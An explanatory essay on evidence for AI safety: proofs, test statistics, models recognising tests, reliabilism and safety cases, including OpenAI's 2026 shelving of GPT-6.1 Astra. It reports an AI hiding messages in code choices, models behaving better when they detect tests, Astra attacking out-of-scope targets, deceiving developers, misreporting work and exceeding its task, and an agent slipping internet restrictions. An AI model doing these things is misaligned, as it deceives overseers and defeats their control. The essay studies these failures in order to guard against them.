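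A malicious AI could also hide information in a product that meets its specification. If a program has 200 places where either of two equivalent expressions would do, the AI's choices could carry a 200-bit message, enough for 25 letters, to another system that could decode it. Ammann suggests asking for a proof that the solution is the only possible one. The AI could then either give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have only one solution, so she would also accept a limit on how much freedom the AI has in choosing.

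With these precautions, people can use a program without trusting the AI that wrote it. But because the checker gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof, a valid proof provides almost no evidence about the AI. A deceptive AI could write excellent proofs about firewalls, and its makers would learn that it was competent but not how it would behave on a task with no checker. They might learn more from what the checker rejects, for example if an AI kept submitting programs that exploited gaps in the specification.

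How far proof can replace trust in AI depends on how much of the work people can specify. Omohundro would let an AI act in a dangerous setting only if it supplied a program or plan with a proof that it was safe. One commenter on his and Goldhaber's essay thought applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but expects that machine learning will remain better at some tasks and that people will still have to deal with the risks there. He adds that an AI restricted to giving advice does not stay restricted for long, because anyone can write a short loop that prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

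The specifications and world models may also bring back the need to trust AI. Ammann wants AI to help people write these, by suggesting parts of a model or finding cases that a specification overlooks, but she wants people to make the final decisions and be able to audit the result. If a model of the power grid is a million lines long, the people auditing it will probably rely on AI to tell them which lines to read. Her thesis lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI systems whose alignment and reliability are unknown.

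A programmer who favours verified code raised a further difficulty in the debate over Dickson's critique. Proving that a program resists attack requires a detailed description of that program, which its developers have, but proving that it will never damage anything else requires a description of everything it might affect. For example, a program might send a series of ordinary requests to an old database and trigger a fault that nobody has discovered. To rule this out, the proof would need an exact model of that database and of every other machine the program could reach.

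## Confidence from tests, track records and informal reasoning

In a 2019 online discussion, an AI safety researcher argued that people can gain confidence in many ways besides proof and trial and error. The researcher gave the example of planning to catch a flight. Travellers seldom have an exact model of everything that could upset their plan, so they have no proof that it will work, and they do not arrive at it by missing flights until one attempt succeeds. Nearly all confidence in today's AI systems comes from tests, records of past use and informal reasoning about how the systems work.

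### Catching a flight

The researcher had asked whether anyone believed that powerful AI needs something close to a proof of safety. People who say it does might mean that building it without a proof would be irresponsible, given what is at stake, or that disaster is nearly inevitable without one. The researcher was unsure about the first claim but thought the second was wrong.

A critic agreed that people often become confident without proof, but replied that nobody knows which principles make this kind of reasoning work. People may therefore be confident without justification, and they can't tell where the reasoning will stop working. The critic expected such reasoning to work fairly well for early general-purpose systems, and increasingly badly for systems far beyond human ability.

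This objection is too demanding when applied to the traveller. Most travellers have caught nearly all their flights, and that record supports their method even if no philosopher can explain it. They can also name some of the conditions the method depends on. Roads and timetables change little from week to week, and nobody is trying to make them miss the plane. The objection is much stronger for superhuman AI, because there is no track record and both conditions may fail.

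The questioner thought the best argument for proof was the one about adversaries, and granted that in computer security, proof may be necessary when an enemy is searching for a weakness. But people can have reasons short of proof to think that a system will not become an enemy. If a system acquires its abilities by learning, it has to learn at some point that working against people is to its advantage, and people might notice this.

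Another participant doubted there would be anything to notice, because a system with a slightly wrong goal might look well aligned until it became more capable. The questioner hoped that decision-makers would know this pattern from milder cases, such as recommendation systems that maximise clicks, and would want a good reason to think it would not recur. The questioner admitted that this argument could not provide more than 99% confidence. A 1% chance of being wrong is very large for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

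AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a related reason for optimism in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. If AI improves gradually, he expects survivable failures to come before unsurvivable ones. He presumes that developers will learn from the early failures and not just patch over them.

Events in 2026 support the first half of this better than the second. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a serious failure that people survived, and OpenAI responded by restructuring its research systems to cut models in training off from the live internet. But in September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report included in thezvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The second failure was much milder, but it involved the same kind of safeguard.

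The participants also disagreed about what lets people extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones. In a related exchange, a defender of mathematical theory compared advanced AI to a spaceship bound for Mars. Engineers can test its parts on Earth, but they need a theory to know what those tests imply about Mars. The reply was that people can extrapolate without mathematics, since programmers regularly solve new problems without proving their code correct. That is true, but programmers usually find out quickly when they are wrong, and a mistake on the spaceship could kill the crew.

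The same sceptic about proof offered a thought experiment in favour of imperfect methods. Someone has to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin produced more heads than tails, without seeing the coin. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. Another never makes a mistake, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because most of its errors do not change which side is ahead. Trying to build the perfect machine, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75% of the time.

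The crude machine does well because its errors are random and most results are not close. If an opponent could choose which toss the machine misreported, a single error would reverse the answer whenever the score was 11 to 10, which happens in about a third of cases. The example is therefore a good argument for using imperfect safety measures against accidents, but a much weaker argument for using them against a system that looks for their flaws.

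### What a clean record shows

Tests have the advantage that statisticians can calculate how much confidence they justify. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the 95% upper bound on *p* comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

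After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise that bound to about one in 630.

This rule makes very low failure rates almost impossible to demonstrate by testing. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing one copy of a system would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

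Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA drew attention to this problem in 1993. They also examined a popular way around it, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But if all three versions share just 1% of their failures, the rate is more than 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli pointed out that establishing independence this precisely would take about as much testing as the voting was meant to avoid. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found in an experiment that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

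Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If people start with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every rate as equally likely, and then see a system run for time *t* without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *s* is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } s) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

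A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 99% chance of lasting another ten hours, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To be confident that a system will keep working for a long period, people need a failure-free record much longer than that period, or some other kind of evidence.

Aviation relies heavily on evidence other than formal proof. Engineers estimate how often hardware fails from data on its components, and they add backups so that no single fault is fatal. They don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, under the industry's software standard, DO-178C, developers trace every piece of code to a written requirement and test it thoroughly, with the strictest demands on the most critical programs. Designs change slowly, investigators publish the causes of accidents, and regulators can order a repair to every aircraft of a type.

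This approach has made flying very safe, but it is informal reasoning, since nobody has proved that following the standard produces software that fails only once in a billion hours. It failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty reading from one sensor could make the plane's software push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

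Chatbot developers can collect trials faster than aircraft makers can. A model that answers ten million requests a day reaches three billion in 300 days. However, somebody has to notice the failures, and a subtly wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash. The count also starts again with each new model, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra about a month after GPT‑6 Astra. The older model's record is some evidence about its successor, but developers cannot simply add it to the successor's own record.

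### When tests differ from use

Like the PAC guarantee, the 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials come from the same source as the cases in use, but it can be adjusted for some distribution shift if people know how large the shift is. If no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in testing, so the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. Suppose medical emergencies make up 0.1% of a chatbot's test questions but 5% of the questions people ask it. Then *k* is at least 50, so 3,000 tests without a failure can at best rule out failure rates above 5%. If some kind of case in use never appears in the tests, *k* is infinite and the tests give no bound.

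This kind of shift is particularly awkward when a model can recognise tests, because real cases then always differ from tests in the one way that affects the model's behaviour. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden flaw that would make it misbehave once in every 1,000 tasks. They run 3,000 tests and see nothing wrong. How much this should reassure them depends on how often a flawed system would recognise a test and behave well.

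| Tests that a flawed system recognises | Chance that it passes all 3,000 | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 22% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 74% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 9.7% |

In the last row, people learn almost nothing from the tests. Running more tests would help, but testers would need a hundred times as many to make up for the AI recognising 99% of them.

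Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025. They asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than on chats. More capable models have appeared since, so Gemini's score may well understate what current models can do.

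A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may not change its behaviour if it does. A study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, also from 2025, provides evidence on both points. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often remarked in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

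Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal features related to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is a promising way to make tests more informative, but it works only if researchers have found the right features.

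A model can also look worse than it is because it knows it is being tested. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT‑6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity work with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. It sometimes invented identities to deceive developers, and sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway because it seemed harmless. The institute warned that Astra's awareness of the simulation might have affected this behaviour.

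If Astra attacked because it had detected that the test was simulated, the 29.2% overstates the danger. But the institute counts the attacks as failures either way, because the model broke its instructions about which targets were in scope. An even older model, GPT‑5.5, made no such attacks, but the institute tested it on a smaller set. If there had been only 50 runs, for example, the 3/*n* rule means that seeing no attacks would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is about the rate for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

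### Knowing when a model will fail

People can still use an unreliable system well if they know which tasks it will fail. A calculator that always got multiplication wrong would still be useful for addition. People can infer a lot about a human expert's abilities from a few examples, since someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly do long division.

Such inferences often fail for language models. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared several generations of models on tasks that ranged from simple sums to science questions. The models did worse on tasks that people find hard, but they were not completely reliable at any level of difficulty. Newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead, which people checking them often accepted as correct.

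In the same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people who had seen a model answer one question changed their expectations about another. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT‑4 could do worse on the questions that people chose to give them, because an impressive answer encouraged people to trust the model with related questions that it could not answer. A better model can therefore cause more harm than a weaker one if its strengths mislead people about its weaknesses.

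More systematic forecasts have done better. In 2025, Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues published a method that rates each question on 18 scales for demands such as knowledge and kinds of reasoning. They applied it to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and profiled how 15 models performed at each level of each scale. Their program uses a model's profile and a new question's ratings to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Its predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT‑4o, and its advantage over other methods was greatest on unfamiliar kinds of task.

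How impressive 88% is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Even so, the result shows that people can partly forecast a network's failures without a theory of how it works. The result concerns a model's ability to answer questions. Misbehaviour would be harder to forecast, because a model that is able to behave well may still not do so.

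In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each prompt in a sample, even if it did not do so when they ran it. The highest probabilities rise in a fairly regular pattern as the sample grows, so the researchers could extend the pattern to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This warns developers of risks too rare for ordinary tests to reveal, as estimates from a network's internals are also meant to do. The forecasts still assume that future prompts come from the same source as the sample and that the pattern continues, but an attacker can choose prompts for which neither assumption holds.

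### Trusting a process that nobody can explain

Some philosophers think a good record can justify trust in a system even if nobody understands how it works. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long operated this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they gave patients lithium for bipolar disorder with little idea why it helped. Clinical trials showed that these drugs worked. London thinks doctors should judge diagnostic AI similarly, by carefully testing its accuracy, and that demanding an explanation of how it works could deprive patients of more accurate diagnoses.

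He also warns that plausible explanations can mislead. Doctors once gave people recovering from heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death and suppressing them seemed likely to prevent it. A large trial then found that patients on some of these drugs were more likely to die.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more general account in 2018, with computer simulations in mind. They drew on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argued that people can have grounds to think a simulation is reliable even if no one could follow all its steps. These grounds include checks of the program against its mathematical model and against observations, tests of whether small changes alter the results, the record of similar simulations, and the judgement of experts.

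Reliabilism offers a partial answer to the critic in the 2019 exchange. On this view, the traveller's confidence is justified if the method of planning is reliable, whether or not anyone knows why. But people deciding whether to deploy an AI system need to know it is reliable before they rely on it. The critic could accept reliabilism and still ask for evidence that human judgement of AI systems remains reliable when those systems are much more intelligent than the people judging them.

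A standard objection to reliabilism is that any process belongs to many types, each with its own record. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998, and it also arises in practice when judging AI. Suppose a model has held ten million ordinary conversations without serious harm, but has broken out of its sandbox in 10 of 200 long tasks as an agent. Its rate of serious failure is about one in a million across all uses, but 5% on long tasks. Someone about to give it another long task should clearly use the 5% rate, but the right comparison is less obvious if the task involves a new tool or lasts ten times as long.

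Other critics dispute the comparison with medicine. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many high-stakes decisions based on tables of data, simple models that people can read are about as accurate as opaque ones, so there is little reason to use opaque models. This is a good objection to using opaque software to decide who gets bail or a loan. It is a weaker objection to language models, since nobody has built a readable program with comparable abilities.

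A record of accuracy can mislead, as in a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One readable model contained the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The rule was accurate for the patients in the records because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If doctors had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, they would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk. Caruana and colleagues assumed that a more accurate but opaque neural network had learned the same rule, and did not think it was safe to use.

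London's standard can accommodate this case, because a proper clinical trial tests what happens when doctors act on the predictions, and would probably have exposed the problem. The standard is harder to apply to a model that can recognise when it is being tested. A trial of aspirin is good evidence about ordinary patients because aspirin acts the same way inside and outside a trial, but such a model might behave differently afterwards.

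### Safety cases in practice

Developers need to combine several kinds of evidence because no single kind is enough, and a safety case is meant to do this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about using safety cases for advanced AI "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

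In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments that a safety case might use. Developers might argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would prevent one. For more capable systems, they might argue that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. In the longer term, they might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Tests can support the argument from inability quite well, provided that the system is trying its best. As systems become more capable, that argument stops being true, and developers have to rely more on controls and on the system's good behaviour. A system's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence for these arguments most.

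On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

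Several recommendations aim to keep the evidence trustworthy. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work stops. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real plans. Developers should also store records of what agents do in a form that no one can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident. Other recommendations aim to limit the damage if the evidence is wrong, for example by having a monitor automatically pause a run and alert staff.

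These are sensible precautions, and the threshold for test recognition addresses one of the weakest points in the evidence. But a threshold based on what a model writes about being tested would miss a model that recognised tests without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi doubts the proposals would be enough, but thinks fully carrying them out would be a very large improvement on current practice.

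The day before the guidelines appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

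The decision is good evidence that tests can stop a release, even when the developer has commercial reasons to go ahead. When models may recognise tests, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A model with bad intentions would have reason to hide them from testers, but few models would have reason to pretend to be deceptive. So people can be fairly confident that GPT‑6.1 Astra had the faults OpenAI found, and less confident that a model which passes the same tests is free of them.

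How a developer responds to a failed test also matters. According to the Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT‑6 from it. Retraining may remove the fault, as repairs to an aircraft do, or it may produce a model that still has the fault but passes the tests. For example, if each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tests seven of them independently and releases the first to pass has a 52% chance of releasing an unsafe model. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for a single use on the final candidate.

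By November, OpenAI had extended its process beyond training. A model now has to pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. It has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. It also measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is easier when a model writes down its intention to cheat.

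Someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and people who want a system to be safe may find a weak argument convincing. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, then about a year old, had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

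OpenAI's advisory group may review the company's decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These reviewers can see more than outsiders, but they belong to the organisation whose product they are judging. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. This body could make the developers' safety cases easier to compare, but it would need independent access to their models and test records to find a mistake that all three had made.
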